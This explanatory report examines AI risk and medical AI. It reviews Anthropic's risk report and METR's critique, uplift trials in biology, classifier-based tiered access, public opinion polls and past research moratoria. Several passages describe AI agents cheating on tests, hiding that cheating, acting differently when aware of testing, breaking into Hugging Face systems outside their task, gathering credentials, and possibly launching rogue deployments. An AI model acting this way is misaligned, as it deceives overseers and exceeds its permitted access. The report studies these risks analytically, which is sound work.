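Developers also use such findings to judge the overall risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in many of the remaining cases. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

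METR's reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

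The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. The review's conclusion is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but much less so about their successors, because limited capability will no longer protect people once developers build more capable models. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the same models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

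### From cheating to extinction

An agent that cheats on a test is a long way from one that could kill everyone. The argument connecting them runs roughly as follows:

1. Training rewards results, so models learn to cheat where cheating pays.
2. Models that cheat on small tasks will also break rules when much more is at stake.
3. More capable models will keep this tendency and hide it better.
4. Some of them will pursue aims that people want to stop, and will resist correction.
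5. People will fail to regain control.
6. Humanity will die out or permanently lose its prospects.

The evidence for the first step is strong. There is also some evidence for the second, which Cawley (2026) states in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Faisal reports that an Anthropic study from August found that models which had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* tested the second step directly by training models on examples of nearly harmless cheating and then giving them tasks with higher stakes. The Hugging Face agents did something similar outside the laboratory when they committed what would be a crime for a person in order to pass an exercise.

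Test conditions could make the danger look greater than it is. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks, a lot of time to think and reduced safeguards. It later found that a model's tendency to attack computer systems during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get. This finding is more reassuring about customers' use than about research inside AI companies, where staff have to run new models before anyone knows which safeguards they need.

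Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. According to XenoSpectrum, newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the UK exercise, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models were aware of being tested. If awareness is the reason, their good behaviour in the test is poor evidence that they would behave well elsewhere.

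Cheating does not always increase with capability. An older OpenAI model, o1-preview, tried to tamper with the chess game in 36% of runs, far less often than o3. But on Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and the newer Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Less frequent cheating can still do more harm if each case is more serious. OpenAI reports that its models' cheats have become more complex as the models have improved. Anthropic lists the possibility of a sudden change in behaviour at larger scale among the limitations of its risk assessment.

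The low scores of the newest models suggest that training can greatly reduce cheating, and OpenAI now rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. Google's accident shows that similar training could teach a model to conceal its cheating. Evaluators can partly distinguish reduced cheating from concealed cheating by checking what an agent did to the files it worked on rather than relying on the agent's account, but this works only for cheats that leave traces they know how to find.

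The later steps have much less support. The Hugging Face agents collected passwords and access that might be useful later, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. But some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the others. Agents determined to stay switched on would not do that, although copies of one model might care little about which of them survive. Their goal was a passing score on a test, and no investigator has reported finding that they planned to take power from people.

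To cause an existential catastrophe, a system would also have to keep running while companies and governments tried to shut it down. METR studied agents from four companies in February and March 2026. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", running without their developer's permission, but could not make it robust. Later models are more capable, so that finding may already be out of date. Researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction therefore depend heavily on judgement about systems that nobody has been able to test.

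### Malfunction or mismanagement

Ward interprets the evidence as human failure. He writes that "nothing malfunctioned" in the chess experiment, because the model pursued its assigned goal in a way nobody had meant to allow. He sees the same pattern in the incidents of 2026, and points out that a person could switch off the safeguard at every step. Dubach similarly stresses that the Hugging Face attack depended on the agents' tools, permissions and network connections as well as on the model.

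Narayanan and Kapoor are right that better management would probably have prevented the attack. It would have failed if OpenAI had isolated the agents properly, and might never have begun if someone had removed the impossible exercises. OpenAI has since tightened its controls and delayed its largest training run, which also supports their expectation that people will learn from small failures.

But an agent can be misaligned without malfunctioning. The agent that ran past the coin behaved exactly as its training had shaped it to. The OpenAI agents did more than follow a badly worded goal, because their instructions told them which flaw to use and they knew that attacking another company was outside their task. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, one of METR's investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last such warning. She could be right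 if more capable agents learn to hide such attacks. The investigators found this one extremely hard to piece together even with the agents' written reasoning.

### Whether medical systems behave this way

None of this evidence comes from a specialised medical system. Systems such as Transpara and AlphaFold cannot browse the web or send messages to other programs. Specialised systems can make dangerous mistakes, as the sepsis program did, but the incidents of 2026 give no reason to expect these systems to escape human control.

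The evidence applies to the general models that scientists use. A laboratory can buy access to GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude, and the same model that cheats on a programming task might analyse the laboratory's data. None of the break-ins began with a medical or scientific task, so they don't show how often an agent would cheat at research. The most likely harm is far from existential. An agent told to find out whether a drug works might exclude patients who did badly from its analysis and report a success. The laboratory might then discover the problem only in an expensive trial.

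## Biology, where the helpful and harmful abilities overlap

An AI system could cause a disaster without breaking any rule, by doing exactly what a murderous user asks. Companies and governments worry about this most in biology, where they also hope for the greatest medical benefits, so a medical exemption from limits on AI is hardest to write for biology.

Researchers who make a live vaccine have to grow the germ that the vaccine protects against. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives this example and adds captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. A scientist doing such work and a poisoner might ask an AI model identical questions. Anthropic warns that skilled attackers know this and disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

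In much of medicine, the helpful and harmful abilities don't overlap. A program that reads mammograms would not help someone make a poison, and a doctor can ask what a blood test means without learning anything dangerous. Anthropic says the overlap is mainly in professional research, including virology, toxicology and the design of new molecules. Some specialised systems also work in these fields. A program that designs molecules cannot copy itself to a server abroad, but someone could use it to design a harmful molecule. A government that exempted all specialised medical AI from general limits would therefore still need rules for some of it.

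### Dangerous discoveries by an obedient system

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that a superintelligence could be dangerous even if it reliably obeyed its users. He writes that as people understand nature better, small groups gain more power to do both good and harm. He asks whether science will one day produce a "recipe for ruin", a simple and cheap procedure that a few people with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage.

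Nobody knows of such a recipe today. Nielsen thinks people will probably find one eventually under present institutions, and that superintelligence would greatly speed up the discovery. Even a perfectly obedient system would then be dangerous in the hands of a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that sought weapons to kill nearly all humans. Nielsen is most concerned with how much power the system gives its users or itself.

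If he is right, allowing superintelligence only for medical research would give little protection. A system that understood the immune system well enough to end infectious disease would probably also understand how to defeat it. Anyone who accepts Amodei's forecast of up to a century of biological progress in ten years should also expect many of that century's dangerous discoveries in the same decade.

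The argument depends on whether recipes for ruin exist. Nielsen admits that belief in them rests largely on intuition, and that physicists and economists tend to have different intuitions. He says better evidence is hard to get because if people can already describe a path to catastrophe in detail, finding it doesn't take a superintelligence, and publishing it might help someone follow it. Those are good explanations, but the evidence would be just as thin if no such recipes existed.

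The same AI that could help an attacker could also help others detect an outbreak or design a vaccine. Nielsen accepts that defences can make a recipe harmless. A germ does little damage in a population that is already immune to it, and missiles are less dangerous if a shield against them already exists.

The order in which people develop attacks and defences therefore matters a great deal. A new vaccine needs trials, factories and distribution, so an attacker may have months to do harm. Other defences work against many germs and can be ready before anyone identifies a threat. For example, building owners can improve ventilation, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can check what their customers order. This is a reason to pace AI until such defences are in place. Pacing does not help against a recipe that no defence could stop. Nielsen thinks the only protection then would probably be to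 suppress the research that leads to it, much as biologists have abandoned work on mirror life (bacteria built from mirror-image molecules).

A recipe for ruin does not necessarily pose an existential risk. Companies' safety rules for biology also concern catastrophes in general, most of which would not cause extinction.

### What novices could do with the models of 2025

Researchers can test part of this danger by measuring uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest such trial in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet and AI models (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people).

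The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus in a laboratory. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Few people in either group finished, so the trial could have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The confidence interval ranges from AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Even at the top of that range, only about one novice in six would have finished with AI. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025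 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it does not show that the models gave no help.

Hong and colleagues found signs of a modest benefit from AI. Among people with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

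The participants' opinions suggest why AI did not help more. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because video shows how to handle equipment better than text does. The models also gave many wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and beginners have trouble recognising them.

A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial removed. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. However, an attacker could work longer than eight weeks and recruit trained people. The trial did not test whether safeguards work, because the developers' safety filters were off.

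The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, helped fund the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main measure in advance and assessed the results without knowing who had used AI, which makes bias less likely.

### Experts and newer models

Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may gain more from AI than novices do, because experts ask better questions and notice mistakes. Their trial did not include experts, and AI companies have since replaced all the models it used several times.

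Anthropic has run exercises with trained biologists and newer models. Its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes one in which five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate and an expert in using AI. The plans from the two teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell them from the others. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

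A later exercise tested Mythos 5.2. According to passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the plans without the model. The estimate for Opus 5.5 had been 8.4 days. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

These results suggest that current models could save trained biologists a lot of time. They are weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because the estimates of time saved are opinions and nobody carried out the plans. Saving time would help biologists who want to protect a crop or treat an infection, but it is a concern because it would also help those who intend harm.

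### Two thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds to decide how tightly to restrict a model's knowledge of biology and chemistry. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make or obtain a known weapon and cause a catastrophe with it. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

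Anthropic treats its strongest models as having reached CB-1, though it says it is hard to be fully confident of this. This does not conflict with the result for novices, because the models are newer and the company is applying the safeguards before it has definite proof that a model can help people carry out an attack, and such proof might come only from an actual attack.

Anthropic has judged each of its models to be below CB-2, but in June 2026 it called its verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it found that Mythos 5.1 still produced few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. It nevertheless kept the restrictions it had added for Mythos 5.

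In November, Anthropic judged Mythos 5.2 to be below CB-2 as well. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees with that decision but complains that the company has not made clear what result would have changed it. He also doubts that the tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

His complaint is fair, because the verdict depends heavily on a few people's opinions. When three chemistry experts rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable colleague's and the third scored it zero. If experts disagree this much about a threshold, a model could cross it without anyone noticing, or a cautious company could restrict a harmless model.

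### One model in two versions

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards. This tiered access already limits a commercial product, and it partly solves the overlap problem by considering who is asking as well as what they ask.

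Fable's safeguards rely on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. When a classifier detects restricted biology, it diverts the request to a less capable model. Honest users greatly outnumber attackers, so most of the requests that even an accurate classifier diverts will come from honest users. Suppose that one biology request in a million comes from an attacker, and that a classifier diverts 99% of those requests but also 1% of honest ones. It would divert about 10,000 honest requests for each dangerous one.

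Blocking 10,000 honest requests by mistake in order to stop one dangerous request could still be worthwhile. If each mistake wasted $10 worth of a scientist's time, 10,000 mistakes would cost $100,000. If the dangerous request had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a pandemic that did $10 trillion of damage, stopping it would be worth about $10 million. These numbers are invented, and the answer would change if one of the honest requests would have led to an important drug years sooner.

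The refusals that Pierson criticised when Fable 5 came out in June 2026 were deliberate. Anthropic launched the model with a very broad classifier, and says the alternative was to withhold it from all users for weeks or months. In the company's own tests, an August update cut the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85%. Most of the improvement was for everyday health questions, education and clinical work.

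Tiered access protects the public against only some dangers. It makes misuse harder for someone without an approved employer, but an approved scientist may have bad intentions that the application doesn't reveal. An attacker whom Anthropic turns away can try another company's model, or download one and remove its safeguards. Governments with weapons programmes may be able to build their own models. Tiered access is also aimed at misuse by people, so it does little about a misaligned model that breaks rules on its own, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

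### What the safeguards cost researchers

In August, even after the update, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Therefore, the people most likely to turn a better model into a treatment were among those who lost the most.

Biologists could not simply switch to the less restricted version, Mythos 5, which Anthropic first gave to a small group of cybersecurity and infrastructure organisations. After US export controls forced it offline, the company restored it to some American organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. In September, the programme for life scientists was still by invitation only, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). By November, Anthropic had expanded the programme and was accepting applications.

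Scientists without approval still meet refusals. The day after the November release, Stephen Turner (2026) wrote in *Do something interesting with Fable 5.2*, "Doing any real bio work you'll likely hit a guardrail", though he was otherwise impressed with the model. This is one user's impression and does not show how often refusals happen.

Anthropic's test results give a rough idea of how much ability the restrictions take away. On a set of general scientific tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the safeguards made almost no difference, though the tasks may have included little restricted biology. On a test of designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, while the less capable Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% without safeguards. A researcher who used an unrestricted Opus instead of Mythos would therefore lose little on that test. But Opus also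 has safeguards, so someone without approval could lose much more.

Anthropic keeps even approved Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to check for misuse. A drug company may be reluctant to leave details of an unpatented molecule on another company's computers, but Anthropic plans to offer a version of this monitoring that keeps the data on the customer's own systems. Results may also be harder to reproduce when a classifier passes part of a project to another model, so IntuitionLabs advises researchers to record which model answered each request.

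Because approval goes to organisations, it is likely to favour large companies and well-known universities. A scientist at a small clinic in Malawi may find it harder to show that her employer is legitimate, even if she studies a disease that the large companies neglect. A refusal could leave her without the best model for years. A laboratory that waits one month for approval loses much less, since a month is under 1% of the 12 years a new drug typically takes. The medical harm from tiered access therefore depends mainly on how many good researchers Anthropic never approves.

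## Surveys of the public, patients, doctors and AI researchers

If companies need a majority's consent to run a risk of extinction, as Häggström argues, it matters what people would agree to. No national poll appears to have asked whether people would accept, say, a 5% chance of human extinction in return for an end to most disease. Pollsters usually ask whether AI is moving too fast, and leave respondents to imagine the benefits and risks of speed.

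Choice experiments, which health researchers already use, would suit the question. Participants choose repeatedly between options that differ in several ways, such as price and accuracy, and statisticians estimate how much of one thing they would give up for another. Researchers have run such experiments on medical AI tools, but they don't seem to have asked participants to weigh a cure against a chance of catastrophe.

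### The nearest questions

Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a forced choice from that year's Axios Harris 100 poll, in which 77% of Americans preferred slow development that would "get it right the first time", even if breakthroughs came later, and 23% preferred speed, even if it led to mistakes. The wording favours caution, because the slow option includes getting it right. It is also vague, since a "breakthrough" could be a cancer cure or a better phone, and a "mistake" could be a wrong answer or the end of humanity.

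Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey for the Future of Life Institute, covers both cures and extinction. It is based on interviews with 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. After reading a description of "superhuman AI", 58% rated "ending disease, aging, and death" a good reason to build it, and 66% rated the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to. The two figures total 124%, so at least 24% of people must have given both answers, but the results don't show which reason they found stronger. Twenty-three percent of respondents called extinction a bad reason not to build it, perhaps because they found the idea far-fetched or misread a rather awkward question.

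A larger share, 83%, called curing diseases a good reason to go ahead when asked about "expert-level AI", which would match skilled professionals without far exceeding them. The two questions differed in both the kind of AI and the promised benefit, so people may want cures without wanting superintelligence, or they may like the idea of curing diseases more than the idea of abolishing death.

Academic surveys can hide the trade-off too. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey in which people placed AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". Someone who expects both major cures and a serious danger of extinction might choose the middle, and so might someone who expects very little of either.

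The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reports the strictest answer, from an Australian survey of 933 people in which 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. The university puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight, so someone who took 2,000 flights would run a total risk of about 1 in 15,000. The lowest of Jones's risk cutoffs, 1.9%, is nearly 300 times that. But people can easily demand an airliner's level of safety when nobody has said what they would have to give up for it, and some of the respondents might accept more risk if a cure depended on it.

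*Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reported a widely shared survey result in which fear of AI outranked fear of a loved one becoming seriously ill. A ranking of fears does not show what trade-offs people would accept. A man whose family is healthy may seldom think about illness, yet accept almost any risk to save his daughter once she is ill.

### Slowing, pausing and banning

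Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. In an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, about a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8% thought it was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

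More people support a ban on superintelligence that could be lifted than a permanent one. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 64% of people thought developers should never build superhuman AI or should build it only after confirming that they can control it and make it safe. Only 30% chose "never". The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 82% of 1,007 likely voters agreed in June 2026 that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. This figure is probably too high, because the institute advocates AI safety policies and people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements.

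Two polls on pausing AI show how much the question format matters. Bryson Gillette asked people whether they supported or opposed each of several policies, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, asked people which of four options came closest to their view. Only 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", while 47% chose slowing down. People who mainly want AI to slow down could also support a pause in the first poll, but in the second they had to choose between the two.

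The two polls were a year apart, so opinion could have changed. An Australian survey avoids that problem because the same people answered both versions. Minderoo (2026) found that a balanced approach to regulation was the most popular choice, but that 69% favoured strict rules when the only alternative was minimal ones.

Many of these opinions are also lightly held. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) described a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. In it, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all respondents named AI as one of their top two issues. People who really expected to die this way would surely rank AI higher, so some of the 27% were probably expressing unease rather than making a forecast.

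People's views can change quickly when they learn more. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which Americans used a dial to rate messages as they heard them. In July, warnings from AI executives did not convince conservatives that AI could cause a catastrophe. In August, the firm told new groups about the attack on Hugging Face, which most of them had not heard of, and many were horrified. The groups were small, and Engagious was looking for messages that would build support for safety rules. But if one news story can change people's minds this much, a poll of people who haven't heard it is a poor substitute for the informed vote Häggström wants. Polls of Americans and Australians also leave out most of the people whose consent he would require.

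Bioethicists such as Jecker worry that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms. Political scientists at the University of Zurich tested this with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, who read headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. According to AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, present dangers such as discrimination and misinformation worried people more than future catastrophes did. This is some evidence against the bioethicists' fear, though reading a few headlines is very different from following years of news coverage.

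### AI in the clinic

Americans also have doubts about existing medical AI. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, 60% were uncomfortable with AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*). People were more open to AI that translates for patients or does paperwork, and they wanted a human to review its work.

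People can feel this discomfort without opposing medical research. For example, a woman may hope that AI finds a drug for her arthritis and still want a doctor to prescribe it. CBS News found that Americans were optimistic about the scientific advances AI might bring.

### The old, the sick and their doctors

Bostrom's timing model implies that self-interested people who are old or sick should want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy. Polls can test whether older people favour faster AI development. YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI in late May. CBS News/YouGov (2026) asked 2,064 adults that month what AI companies are trying to achieve. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* reports how urgent voters consider regulation.

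| Opinion | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing at about the right pace (YouGov) | 28% (under 45) | 18% (45 and over) |
| Regulating AI is urgent (Fox News) | 69% (under 30) | 84% (65 and over) |
| AI companies are pursuing medical advances (CBS News/YouGov) | 65% (under 30) | 79% (65 and over) |

Older people are more likely to believe that companies are working on medical advances, but they are also more cautious about AI. The age gap is modest, since majorities of every age group told YouGov that AI was moving too quickly, and the Axios Harris result was much the same across generations. The gap may also be narrowing, as Gallup (2026) found that young adults in particular had become more sceptical of AI that year, and Yam and colleagues found them more pessimistic than in 2022 about what AI would do for patients.

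These results don't refute Bostrom's formula, which describes what people should want if they expect a successful superintelligence to keep them alive for centuries. Probably few 80-year-olds expect that, and many may put their grandchildren first. But most older people are not asking for faster development, which is relevant to any argument for speed made on their behalf.

The prediction about the sick remains untested. Pollsters routinely break down their results by age, party and education, but seldom by health. Cason and Pierson disagree about whether patients can wait, and nobody knows which of them more patients agree with. A charity with a large register of cancer patients could answer that question in a few weeks. Doctors' views are hardly better known, because surveys of doctors mostly cover tools they might use at work rather than the pace of frontier development.

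### What AI researchers expect

The most widely cited survey of AI researchers dates from 2023, long before this year's break-ins. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in the field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces one of their questions, about how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer among the 1,321 people who responded to it was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. Researchers in the survey also disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, so neither side of the argument about limits can cite it as evidence of a professional consensus.

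Roughly one in seven of the approximately 20,000 researchers invited took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer because he thought many of them were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many sceptics did the same, the survey exaggerates how worried the field is.

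Researchers sound less worried when they describe their concerns in their own words. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* summarises answers from nearly 4,000 researchers, most of whom wrote about everyday problems with how people use AI rather than existential threats. The two surveys are compatible, since a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still think first of biased software.

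Surveying a different group changes the number far more. An audience at a Harvard event on existential risk gave a mean answer of 50.5% to an adapted version of the 2023 question before the speakers began. People who choose to attend such an event are likely to be worried already.

### Why the estimates differ so much

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from well-known individuals, ranging from less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety. Some estimate the chance that everyone dies, while others also count a future in which people survive but permanently lose power. They also make different assumptions about how hard alignment is and whether governments will intervene. Someone who expects a strict treaty can give a low figure while believing that superintelligence would be deadly without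 one.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that experts' disagreement partly reflects how familiar they are with the main ideas of AI safety. He also found that experts fall into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The worried camp's greater familiarity with AI safety does not prove it right, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

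An average of researchers' estimates of extinction risk is much less informative than an average of measurements. If a thousand people guess the weight of an ox, their errors go in both directions and largely cancel out. But AI researchers have read many of the same arguments, so their errors could all go in the same direction, and none of them has seen a forecast of extinction tested. An average can also hide disagreement. For example, the average of LeCun's and Yampolskiy's estimates is about 50%, which both men would reject.

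Regular forecasters have the same difficulty. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated) reports that, as of March 2026, users of the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, and attribute about 3 percentage points of that to AI. Metaculus can score its users on elections and product launches, but it can't reward a correct prediction of extinction because no one would be alive to receive the reward.

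A government's choice of whose risk estimate to use can still decide what a model implies it should do. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, with safety improving by 10% a year, the researchers' median of 5% and mean of 16.2% both imply an immediate launch, while the Harvard audience's 50% implies waiting more than nine years.

### Whether cures would win people over

AI executives often answer public hostility by promising to cure cancer. Teslo (2026), who campaigns for faster clinical trials, argued in September in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* that this misunderstands what people fear. She thinks complaints about data centres' water and electricity use express a deeper fear that machines will make people unnecessary. She cites an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in which 64% worried about AI taking jobs, the most common fear in every state. A job provides income, status, belonging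 and some control over one's life, and a cure replaces none of these. Teslo trained in biology and considers curing disease a noble aim, but she does not think a vague promise of it is worth a permanent loss of purpose for most people.

Some of the polling fits her account. CBS News/YouGov found that 71% of Americans already believed AI companies were pursuing medical advances, but 78% thought the companies were trying to replace workers, and the same share thought they wanted power. Labow reports that about eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and a similar share wanted the same for protecting workers. In Engagious's focus groups, the message that AI is "dehumanizing" did much better than the message that it makes people stupid.

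But Americans do value cures. Curing diseases was the most popular reason for building expert-level AI in the Bryson Gillette survey. The focus groups suggest that the promise fails for a simpler reason, which is that people didn't believe many of the claims about health and longevity. If disbelief is the main obstacle, one cure that clearly came from AI might change more minds than Teslo expects.

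The polls on jobs are also inconclusive. Teslo points out that Americans would much rather have well-paid jobs than direct income support from the government, but that could be because work gives them a purpose or because they expect the next government to cut the support. Money is clearly a large part of the fear about jobs. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people in March and found that 72% were concerned that AI would drive down wages for people like themselves, while 79% were concerned that young people would have fewer job opportunities.

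An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could tell a random half of their participants about a real patient whom an AI-designed drug had cured, check whether they believed the story, and then ask all participants how fast AI should develop. If those told the story believed it but still wanted AI to slow down as much as the other half did, that would be good evidence for Teslo's view.

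## Earlier limits on risky research and what they cost

Scientists and governments have restricted promising medical research in the past because they feared a disaster. Three cases from biology give some idea of how such limits work and what patients lose because of them. Drug approval is also a useful comparison because economists have tried to count the deaths that caution causes.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

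In 1971, the microbiologist Robert Pollack phoned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. Berg's group planned to join bacterial genes to the DNA of a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One of Berg's students was interested in growing the virus's DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that Pollack thought it would be "a real disaster" if such a virus turned out to cause cancer in people.

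By 1974, scientists could use recombinant DNA technology to cut and join DNA from many different species. That July, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted that they had little data on the danger and that some worthwhile research would be delayed or abandoned. They proposed an international meeting early the next year to discuss what to do.

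The request had no legal force, but Berg (2004) says in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that scientists universally observed it. About 150 molecular biologists then met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. One of them, Sydney Brenner, promoted the use of bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the last morning, the participants voted overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards. Four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter. The next day, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for government-supported laboratories.

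The pause lasted seven months if it ended with that vote. Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, counts it as two years, ending with the full NIH rules of June 1976. Some experiments waited longer because the rules confined them to high-security laboratories, which were scarce. According to Fredrickson, NIH did not substantially relax the Asilomar terms until the end of 1978.

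The first medical product of the technology was human insulin made by bacteria, which reached patients in 1982. The pause probably delayed it by less than two years, if at all. The 1974 letter asked scientists only to be careful about putting animal genes into bacteria, not to stop. Research on related methods also continued. Stern reports that during the pause, chemists learned to read DNA about ten times as fast and completed an artificial gene. Genentech used an artificial gene to win the race to make human insulin.

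People with diabetes could already inject insulin from pigs and cattle, so probably few died waiting for the genetically engineered kind. A late start for the whole field would also have delayed the hormones and vaccines that followed, and there seems to be no estimate of that loss. Berg recalls that useful products took longer than scientists had predicted, mainly because genes were harder to manipulate than expected.

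The feared diseases never appeared. Berg says scientists did hundreds of millions of these experiments over the next 30 years without any documented harm to public health. He still thinks the pause was worthwhile, because the scientists' openness won the public's trust and helped prevent restrictive laws. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, counts 16 such bills in Congress from 1977 onwards, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium. The voluntary pause may therefore have saved medicine from a longer compulsory one, though there is no way to check.

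### The pause on gain-of-function research

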